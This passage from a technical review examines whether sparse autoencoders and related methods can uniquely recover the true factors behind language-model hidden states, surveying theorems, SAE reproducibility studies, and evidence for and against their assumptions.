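Even when prediction makes the hidden state a linear function of the factors, h = Az, the matrix A remains unknown. Standard linear ICA can find A only if the hidden state has at least as many dimensions as there are factors, and language probably has far more factors than that. But if only a few factors are active in any one text, the data can determine A even when there are more factors than dimensions.

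Suppose we add a third factor, formality, to the toy corpus, and every paragraph is neutral (0) in all respects but one. A model stores the three factors in a hidden state with two entries:

h₁ = tone + truthfulness + formality, h₂ = tone − truthfulness.

| Paragraph | Tone, truthfulness, formality | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Mostly false | 0, −0.8, 0 | −0.8, 0.8 |
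| Somewhat formal | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

In general, we can't work out three unknown numbers from two. But if we plot the hidden states of many such paragraphs, they form three lines through the origin. Warm and curt paragraphs lie on a rising diagonal, true and false ones on a falling diagonal, and formal and informal ones on the horizontal axis. The directions of these lines, (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0), are the columns of A, up to order and scale. We can then use a new paragraph's position to tell which factor is active and how strongly.

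If two factors could be active at once, the points would fill the plane and the lines would disappear. Even knowing A wouldn't be enough to recover the factors, because the hidden state (0.5, 0) could come from a formality of 0.5, or from a tone and a truthfulness of 0.25 each.

The spark condition excludes this ambiguity. If at most k factors are active at once, the condition requires that no set of 2k or fewer columns of A be linearly dependent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Two explanations of the same hidden state can differ in at most 2k factors, so both can be right only if the columns for those factors are linearly dependent. A space with d dimensions has at most d linearly independent directions, so k can be at most d/2, which is 1 in the example.

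An analyst also has to learn the matrix A. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older theorem that covers this. If two matrices satisfy the spark condition, and both explain the same sufficiently varied examples with at most k active factors in each, the matrices differ at most in the order and scale of their columns. For n factors, the theorem uses k × C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k factors. That is 9 examples for three factors with one active, 940,800 for 16 factors with three active, and more than 10¹⁹⁴ for 4,096 factors with 40 active, the size of a small SAE. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

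### When the hidden state has enough room

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training on labels makes the hidden state linear in the factors, and what can then separate the factors. For a language model, the label would be the next token. They assume that the label probabilities are softmax(Wz), where z is the vector of factors and W is a fixed matrix with one row per label. The rank r of W, after subtracting the average row from each row, is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the label.

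They consider two ways the data could arise. In the generative process, the label comes first, as when a person thinks of a digit and then draws it. For each label, the factors follow their own exponential distributions, so they are never negative, and small values are common and large ones rare. Every factor then matters for the label, and r equals the number of factors n. In the discriminative process, the factors come first, as when someone looks at a picture and labels it. The label may depend on only a few combinations of the factors, so r can be smaller than n.

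In both cases, if the hidden state has at least r entries, a classifier with the lowest possible loss has

h(z) = Az + ν(z),

where ν(z) is a part of the hidden state that doesn't affect the predictions and may contain anything. The proof compares log-ratios of label probabilities, as in the previous section.

When h has fewer than r entries, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder would have to output h = 0 for a range of factor values that require different predictions, so the model would predict the same probabilities for all of them. A nonlinear encoder can do better by adjusting h for just those values, but then no matrix relates the hidden state to the factors.

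Zhou and Klindt tested this threshold with r = 8 and 64 labels. They gave the hidden state 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 entries and trained a linear and a nonlinear encoder for each size, with three distributions of factors and ten random seeds per setting. Below 8 entries, the nonlinear encoder predicted better in every setting. With 8 or 10 entries, both predicted almost perfectly. However, because the encoders received the true factors as input, the experiment tests what the best representation looks like, not whether training can undo an unknown mixing function.

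### One factor per neuron

In the generative process, further constraints can remove the blend. Zhou and Klindt assume that the hidden state has exactly n entries, or neurons, and that none can be negative, as in a layer that ends by replacing negative numbers with zero. They also assume that, among equally good classifiers, training finds the one with the smallest average squared activation. They hold the total variance of the activations within each label fixed on average, so that the network can't just shrink everything. Under these conditions, each neuron carries exactly one factor.

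To see why, consider a neuron that outputs az₁ + bz₂. Its average squared activation includes 2ab times the average of z₁z₂, which is positive because the factors are never negative. This term is zero only if a or b is zero. Suppose that, for some label, both factors average 1, and that two neurons carrying one factor each have average squared activations that total 4. If the neurons output 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ instead, the variance stays the same but the total rises to 5.92. If a or b were negative, blending could lower the total, which is why the theorem needs activations that are never negative.

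Training did not always find this solution. In simulations with five nonlinearly mixed factors, only three of ten runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million steps. All ten reached it after Zhou and Klindt added weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The assumption about signs mattered even more. Flipping the sign of each factor with 10% probability lowered the average MCC from 0.994 to 0.770, and raising the probability to 50% lowered it to 0.049. A factor like tone, which runs from curt to warm, would therefore have to become two factors, curtness and warmth. The hidden states of language models also usually have negative entries, and there is no reason to expect exactly as many factors as entries.

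### More factors than dimensions

The discriminative process allows more factors than dimensions. Suppose at most k of the n factors are active at once, and the label depends on them only through r combinations, A*z. If A* satisfies the spark condition and the hidden state h has at least r entries, Zhou and Klindt prove that the learned matrix A discards the same information as A*. A therefore also satisfies the spark condition, so anyone who knows A can recover all n factors by finding the sparsest z that gives the observed h.

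They offer this to explain why SAEs work, but it does not quite match the superposition hypothesis. In the theorem, the process behind the data compresses n factors into r combinations, and the model has enough dimensions for all r. In superposition, the model has too few dimensions. Their result on nonlinear distortion doesn't settle that case either, because it assumes that the factor values fill a region of n-dimensional space. Sparse factors never do, just as the three lines in the example don't fill three-dimensional space. So neither theorem covers the case where the factors are sparse and the model has too few dimensions for the combinations that matter.

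In the experiment, 16 factors affected 64 labels through eight combinations, and the hidden state had eight entries. With one, two or three factors active at once, a sparse solver that used the learned matrix recovered the factors almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder explained only about half of their variation. The realistic test is dictionary learning, which must find both the matrix and the factors from hidden states alone. Its MCC was about 0.86 with one active factor and fell markedly with two or three, although the spark condition held throughout, so the usual algorithms may fail to find a unique answer even when one exists. The experiment also assumed the linear form of h, because it used a linear encoder that received the true factors.

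Zhou and Klindt looked for indirect evidence in real networks. If two networks separate the same factors, a neuron with one clear meaning in the first should have a close counterpart in the second. They scored each neuron's interpretability automatically and compared the score with the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in another network. The two measures were positively related for every pairing of four vision models. The relation was weaker for three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which they tested on single words without context. Any theory in which networks learn similar simple features would predict the same pattern, so the results only weakly support this one.

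They also list assumptions that rarely hold exactly in real data, such as that all labels are equally common and that the factors are equally unpredictable under every label. Moderate violations often did little harm in their simulations. They write that the largest gap is not knowing whether a true sparse process exists, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question" that neither data nor theory will settle.

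### Do two sparse autoencoders agree?

Researchers use SAEs to attempt this kind of recovery on a real model's hidden states. An SAE's dictionary corresponds to A, and its code, the list of active entries and their strengths, corresponds to z. Since nobody knows the true factors, researchers often train several SAEs from different random seeds and compare them. If the hidden states determined the dictionary and training reliably found it, all the runs would learn the same one.

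Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that such SAEs share only some of their features. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. An SAE uses one direction to detect a feature and another to rebuild the hidden state. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

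Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its counterpart in the other run was almost unrelated to it. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but a convincing label for a feature doesn't guarantee that another run would contain that feature.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries of each code, come close to meeting the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions and three features active at once, a TopK SAE recovered the true dictionary with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. On a language model's activations, the features learned in two TopK runs matched with an average similarity of about 0.80.

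This average of 0.80 does not necessarily contradict Paulo and Belrose's result, since it could mean that every feature matches at 0.80, or that two thirds match perfectly and the rest at 0.40. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries match each other less well. The two studies do seem to disagree about design, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than standard ones even at the same sparsity. In their artificial test, Song and colleagues gave the SAE the correct number of features and the correct k, which nobody knows for a real model.

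SAE features become more reproducible with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the hidden states nearly as well as the reference, so low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the features are reproducible.

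According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features cluster in small subspaces that are themselves reproducible. If so, sparsity may separate groups of factors but leave the factors within each group blended.

### One dictionary, two readings

Even a perfectly stable dictionary wouldn't guarantee stable readings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, any SAE can be replaced by another that uses the same dictionary and reconstructs the data equally well, but activates different entries for some inputs. In the three-factor example, two SAEs could both learn the directions for tone, truthfulness and formality. For the hidden state (0.5, 0), the first might activate the formality entry and the second the tone and truthfulness entries. A monitor that tracked the truthfulness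 entry would then read 0 with the first SAE and 0.25 with the second.

Their remedy builds on the restricted isometry property, a classical condition which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ and every sparse code z, where D is the dictionary. In words, rebuilding a vector from its code must roughly preserve length, so any few entries must point in nearly perpendicular directions. The three-factor dictionary fails because tone and truthfulness at 1 and formality at −2 cancel to zero. Checking every combination of entries in a large dictionary is impossible. Nelson and colleagues therefore use an approximate version, which covers only combinations that occur in the data. They take two random inputs, pool the entries active in either, and require the inequality to hold for every code that uses only those entries.

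If two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct the data with little error, their dictionaries and codes must nearly match, up to order and sign, and any mismatch must shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also assumes that entries occur in varied combinations and strengths, so that no two entries always appear together. Like the seed comparisons, this result concerns whether runs agree and doesn't show that they recover the true factors.

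Nelson and colleagues then made three changes to a TopK SAE:

- They let entries take negative values, so that a direction and its opposite no longer need separate entries.
- They added a penalty that pushes jointly active entries towards perpendicular directions.
- They replaced the encoder's single step with five, because one step is often too crude to find the best sparse code.

The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed as each change was added. "Dictionary" is the average similarity of matched directions. "Codes" is the number of entries active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

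| SAE | Artificial data: dictionary | Artificial data: codes | Pythia-160M: dictionary | Pythia-160M: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data, the full set of changes made the runs almost identical, but this data contained negative values, which favoured the new design over TopK. On Pythia, allowing negative values helped most. With 40 active entries per input, it raised the number of active entries shared by two runs from about 23 to about 31. Adding the penalty then lowered the agreement between the SAEs' own codes, but it raised agreement from 0.40 to 0.47 when a separate sparse solver computed the codes from the learned dictionaries.

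The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia, but its codes were the least stable, slightly less stable than those of the original TopK design. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to optimisation, because an encoder that reconstructs the hidden states so well is evidently expressive enough. It is also possible that Pythia's hidden states are not sums of a few fixed directions, in which case no encoder would fix the instability.

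### Would random directions do as well?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested recovery directly on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and the SAEs had the right dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. Three other designs found almost none (one found three of the 3,200), although they still explained about 67% of the variance.

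Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much rarer than others, as seems to be the case for features of real text. TopK found 43% of the directions and the other designs found 7 to 9%, although all of them explained about 71% of the variance. They mostly found the most common directions, which is a problem for safety monitoring because a developer may care most about behaviour that almost never appears in the data.

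For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three deliberately restricted versions. The first kept the dictionary fixed at random directions, and the second instead fixed the directions that detect features at random. The third trained the dictionary but required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual tests measured whether an SAE had found real features, the fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher than these baselines.

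On Gemma-2-2B, the trained sparse autoencoders scored slightly higher than the baselines on two tests and slightly lower on a third. They scored 0.90 against the baselines' 0.87 on whether a written description of a feature predicts when it is active, and 0.72 against 0.69 on detecting a known concept from one feature. On changing one fact about a subject without changing others, they scored 0.72 against 0.73.

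These figures make the comparison look somewhat more damning than it is, because the best editing and reconstruction results came from the third baseline, which can still learn a good deal. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to almost any concept, and a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to that point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the concept. With the dictionary completely frozen, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variance explained was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a fully trained SAE, so training does add something. But a sensible description and a good benchmark score are poor evidence that a feature is one of the true factors. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

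### Sparse probabilities instead of sparse features

SAEs may also have trouble because they assume the wrong quantity is sparse. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of the log-posterior theorem in which the hidden state is a linear blend of the log-probabilities of individual concepts given the context. A concept that is almost certainly present, with a probability of 0.99, has a log-probability of −0.01, while one that is almost certainly absent, with a probability of 0.01, has a log-probability of −4.6. An ordinary sparsity penalty pushes these values towards zero, so it would favour treating every concept as present.

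Liu and colleagues therefore convert the learned values back into approximate probabilities and apply the penalty to those, so that few concepts are likely at once. They also remove the step that sets negative values to zero in most SAEs, because log-probabilities are never positive.

They compared the learned features with supervised probes for the 27 word-pair concepts from the previous section. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for their method and 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs, across Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Their features also did slightly better than SAE features as inputs for 113 classification tasks with few training examples, but this difference was not statistically significant.

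The change of penalty follows sensibly from the theorem, but nothing guarantees that the result is unique. The sparse-dictionary theorems that Liu and colleagues cite require most of the blended numbers to be zero. Here, when the context settles which concepts are present, at least half of the log-probabilities are far from zero. On this test, the change improves agreement with probes for concepts chosen in advance, but this does not show that it recovers concepts nobody labeled.

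### Concepts that occur together

Sparsity can separate factors only if they sometimes appear apart. Mueller and colleagues used their labelled sentences to test how well SAEs separate concepts that often occur together. They increased how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and scientific subject matter, appeared together in the training sentences. For each concept, they measured the correlation between its label and the best single feature.

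Supervised probes beat every type of SAE, usually by a wide margin, until the correlation between the concepts reached 0.9. The probes' scores began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between pairs of texts, kept a steady score throughout, as their theory predicts, but scored lower than the probes over most of the range.

The SAEs' main weakness was that they spread each concept over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features to detect a concept as well as it could, so someone who looked only at the best feature would miss part of the concept.

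Mueller and colleagues also looked for the cause of the side effects of artificially increasing a feature. They increased two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case, so the side effects don't come from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods over SAEs for anyone who already knows which concepts to look for.

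## Do language and large models meet these assumptions?

A guarantee applies to a language model only if the text and the training satisfy the guarantee's assumptions. Nobody knows the true factors behind ordinary text, so researchers can't test most of these assumptions directly. But there is a fair amount of indirect evidence, which is much less favorable to some assumptions than to others.

### Independent factors

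Most nonlinear ICA theorems, including the one for the iVAE, require the factors to be independent, at least for any fixed value of the side variable u. But many of the concepts people use are nested. For example, every text about a mammal is also about an animal. If 10% of texts are about animals and 4% are about mammals, only 0.4% would be about both if the two were independent, but the true figure is 4%. Conditioning on any side variable, such as the website or month, would not remove this dependence, because every mammal is still an animal.

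Nested concepts are common. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

Factors can remain dependent even if they are redefined so that one records whether a text is about an animal and another records what sets mammals apart from other animals, because the second has a value only when the first is present. Models do seem to separate these two factors, since the vector for "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is weak evidence because of the comparison used, which replaced the "animal" vector with a random vector r. In a space with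 thousands of dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to the "mammal" vector m, so (m − r) · r is about −‖r‖². That can't be close to zero whatever the model has learned, so the real concepts were bound to look special by comparison. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects more broadly that the same geometry appears practically everywhere, including where it should not.

Theorems that allow dependent factors are therefore better candidates for text. These include Ahuja and colleagues' theorems on interventions and Liu and colleagues' theorems on next-token prediction.

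### Text that determines its factors

Nearly all the recovery theorems assume that different factors always lead to different observations. Liu and colleagues dropped this assumption in their work on next-token prediction because different combinations of concepts can lead to the same words, and because a speaker's intent or tone can shape a sentence without being visible in it.

For example, a paragraph that says Lyon is the capital of France may come from someone who is lying or someone who is mistaken. Suppose 30% of the people who write this exact paragraph are lying. Even the best possible encoder can only output a 0.3 probability that the writer is lying, because its input is the same in both cases. More data would make this estimate more accurate but wouldn't reveal which writers lied.

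Longer texts leave less doubt about their underlying factors, and a few words are enough to identify some, such as the language. But even simple concepts often remain uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' rough measurement with 27 probes, the most likely combination of concepts seldom had a probability above 0.25. So for most factors, the realistic target is how strongly the text supports each possible value, rather than the value itself.

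### Enough varied conditions

The word "diversity" is used for two different requirements. Two models with the same predictions can be guaranteed to have representations that match up to a linear map only if their token vectors point in enough different directions. Large vocabularies and random starting weights make this almost certain. Recovering the true factors also requires the conditions in the data to change those factors in enough different ways, which a large vocabulary doesn't ensure.

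Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, point out that practitioners often confuse this kind of variety with the quantity of data. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, varied the first while holding the second fixed. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on SCAN, an artificial set of commands that combine words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". Every model saw 100,000 training examples, but the share of distinct commands these covered ranged from 4% to 80% across models. At low coverage, the models' representations of the words clustered by role, with actions in one group and operators in another, while at higher coverage they spread out more evenly. Variety therefore affected how well the models separated concepts.

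There is less evidence from real text. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose two terms often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Frequency and variety are different, but a factor that rarely appears has few chances to vary, so this result is discouraging for efforts to recover rare and dangerous behaviour.

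### As many dimensions as factors

Linear recovery also requires the hidden state to have at least as many entries as there are independent ways for the factors to affect the next token. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a hidden state with 4,096 entries. Nobody knows how many independent ways there are in English, but thousands of names of people, places and products can each become more or less likely largely on their own, so the number may well exceed 4,096.

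In theory, a model can store extra factors as overlapping directions without losing anything, provided that few are active at once. Lu and colleagues argue that real models do lose information, because hidden states are noisy and noise makes overlapping directions hard to tell apart. For a set S of directions that matter to a task, they define compositional interference as

CI = max over i in S of (1/|S|) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|,

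where the sum runs over the other directions j in S. For two directions, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 for perpendicular directions, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.43 at 30 degrees. Adversarial Concept Search uses this score to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong, without running the model on any of the combinations.

In one test, Lu and colleagues used two-step questions, such as when the author of *1984* was born. They took hidden states from the two separate questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, and kept only cases where the model answered both correctly, so that any error came from combining them. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy in Llama-3.2-3B was −0.855. In a second test, they compared the hidden state for an English fact with the main directions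 of variation in another language, to predict whether the model would know the fact in that language. The resulting score predicted this better than a simple baseline for every language in Llama-3.2-3B and every language except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

Grouping questions averages out much of the noise, so −0.855 overstates how well the score predicts any single error. Poor learning might also explain the link, by giving a concept both a messy direction and a high error rate. Lu and colleagues ruled out several such explanations for SCAN, including command length and how often words occurred together. Overlap alone doesn't prove that a model has run out of dimensions, since an invertible blend can tilt two directions towards each other even when there are dimensions to spare. But the results suggest that models don't use their dimensions as losslessly as the sparse-recovery theorems assume.

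### Log-linear dependence on the factors

Several theorems assume that the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is a weighted sum of the factors. If this assumption holds, a concept such as gender should correspond to one direction. Changing "king" to "queen" should then move the token's vector in about the same direction as changing "man" to "woman".

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA-2 7B. For each concept, they took pairs of words that differ only in that concept and computed the difference between the two words' vectors. They found that these differences were more closely aligned with the concept's overall direction than differences between random pairs were. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, the pattern held for gender, plurals, translation and capital cities, but not for the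 relation between a thing and its parts.

Park, Choe and Veitch also reported that concepts which can vary separately have perpendicular directions. This claim depends on how we measure angles, because a model's predictions do not fix them, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore chose a particular inner product, which for two directions u and v is

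uᵀ Cov(w)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(w) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. Lee and colleagues report that random concepts also come out nearly perpendicular under this measure. The parallel differences are the sounder result, and they are also the part that all models with the same predictions must share. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point when it describes the hypothesis as a family, whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same.

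Finding a linear representation also depends on looking for the right concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers first trained linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, and these were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99% in a middle layer, so the model did represent the board linearly, but as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

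Some features have no single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the days of the week lie on a circle inside language models, as do the months of the year. The tests included 49 questions of the form "two days from Monday" and 144 about months, and interventions indicated that the models used the circles to compute their answers.

A circle is still partly readable with linear tools. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. If we measure how far each lies in Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. But no weighted sum of the coordinates can give a day's position in the week, because Sunday and Monday, the last and first days, are neighbours on the circle. The usual form of ICA, which looks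 for non-Gaussian directions, also can't find natural axes in this plane. If all seven days are equally common, the average fourth power of the scores is 0.375 in every direction, so no direction looks less Gaussian than another. Recovery up to a linear map would preserve the plane that contains the circle, but recovery "up to permutation and rescaling" has no clear meaning for a factor that needs two coordinates.

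*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the model arranges the days in a circle. Its tests on Llama-3.1-8B include 6,720 prompts that express doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". If the model used a ring, growing doubt between Monday and Thursday should move its hidden state through the positions for Tuesday and Wednesday. If each day has its own spoke, or direction, the state can instead be a mix of Monday and Thursday, which would fit the linear theorems better.

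The weekday dispute may not generalise, because Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Numbers used in addition form a spiral in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA-3 8B, and token positions form concentric shells in an older type of network. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an image feature for rabbits that has a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Many of these shapes appear in middle layers, so they don't contradict theorems about the last hidden state, but they do mean that those theorems can't justify treating every concept in the middle of a network as a single direction, as users of linear probes and SAEs often do.

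### Sparse activity, and neurons that may already be readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay focuses on neurons, the units inside a network's MLP blocks, which come between one hidden state and the next. Researchers took a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, as a sign of superposition because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

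Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools instead. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, so one neuron might respond to all cars instead of one kind. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of dimensions would make the recovered factors coarser rather than tangle them.

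Cammarata's essay gives a preliminary estimate for one language model, Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

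In theory, neurons might be readable when hidden states are not, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. We can blend the entries of a hidden state with any invertible matrix if the next layer undoes the blend, but blending neurons before the nonlinear function would change the result. Neurons therefore have axes of their own, much as independent noise gives axes to the latent numbers in a VAE. These axes may not match the true factors, however. In simulations by Zhou and Klindt, networks with non-negative outputs recovered individual factors when the factors were sparse and non-negative, but left them blended when the factors lay on a sphere.

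Three other studies from 2026 support parts of the essay:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output, not only at what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce "John" in two unrelated facts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.
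- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. ("Experts" are blocks of neurons that this model uses for only some tokens.) The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, which covered only strong activations, simulating a neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

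The sparsity result looks less impressive across other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. For the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share is 12 to 18%, depending on the method, when the count includes an expert that is always active.

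The uniqueness theorems limit the number of active factors to half the number of entries in the hidden state. The largest Gemma 3 model has hidden states with 5,376 entries, so its limit is 2,688. It has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on average. Even this small share of its neurons would exceed the limit if each neuron stood for a separate factor. Several neurons may well serve the same factor, though, so the model may still meet the limit.

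Critics have also questioned how much follows from readable neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model. Hilton's objection could hold even if most neurons have a single function, just as someone could know every word in a book without having read it.

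### Training that reaches the optimum

The theorems apply to models with the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues warn that near this optimum, models with nearly the same loss can differ in kind. Their example is grokking, where the training loss levels off long before a network finds the solution that works on new data. Similarly, in the experiment on Qwen's weak activations, removing most of the activity in the experts changed the loss by only a few per cent.

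They also criticise the models of data that the theorems use. SimCLR trains an image network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture. A theorem shows that SimCLR can recover the true factors if the alterations change all factors equally. In practice, SimCLR depends on heavy cropping, which changes some factors much more than others. Later work allows alterations of different strengths but still doesn't explain why some dimensions of a trained representation carry no information.

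However, recovery can succeed even when the assumptions fail. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues note that networks with enough dimensions and training time sometimes learn factors that no theorem covers. They take this as a reason to build theories from what networks do in practice. A developer who relied on such a success today could not know when it would stop.

### Do separately trained models converge?

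If training identifies a representation, separate models should end up with similar ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with different designs, training goals and even types of data converge on the same representation. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues suggest that identifiability could explain part of this convergence. Many training methods minimise some form of cross-entropy, the type of loss used to train classifiers, and according to the theorems, these methods can recover the same factors up to a linear map. In several experiments, researchers have connected the representations of separate networks with simple maps.

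Researchers usually fit these maps on paired examples, where both models process the same input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) translates between the vector spaces of different text models without pairs. This is a more demanding test because the translator has to match the overall shapes of two clouds of points, and if the clouds were round, it couldn't tell one rotation from another. The method's success suggests that text representations have a distinctive shape, which linear ICA also needs.

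The convergence is far from universal. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues cite a comparison of image networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The networks' representations were often similar, but those of vision transformers matched the others less well. If one network has dropped a factor that another has kept, no invertible map can relate their representations. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can hold only for some models, and that nobody has yet explained mathematically when it does.

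Even perfect convergence would be evidence only of statistical identifiability. Most language models learn from overlapping web text, so they might all learn the same blend of factors, and their agreement would make that blend look more trustworthy than it is.

### The assumptions side by side

The verdicts below apply to each assumption in the form that the theorems need, for ordinary text and current language models.

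| Assumption | Results that need it | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors are independent, at least given u | Nonlinear ICA, iVAE, structural sparsity | Some concepts can vary separately | Nested concepts, such as mammal and animal | False |
| Text determines its factors | Nearly all recovery theorems; approximately, the log-posterior theorem | A few words settle the language | Ambiguity and unspoken intent | False |
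| Token vectors are diverse | Agreement between models with equal predictions | Large vocabularies, random starting weights | None of note | Plausible |
| Conditions change the factors in enough ways | iVAE, recovery through classification | Many sources, authors and next tokens | Overlapping conditions; no linear representation found for rare relations | Doubtful |
| At least as many dimensions as effective factors | Linear recovery | Small image models learn coarser concepts, not tangled ones | Vocabularies far larger than hidden states; interference predicts errors | Doubtful |
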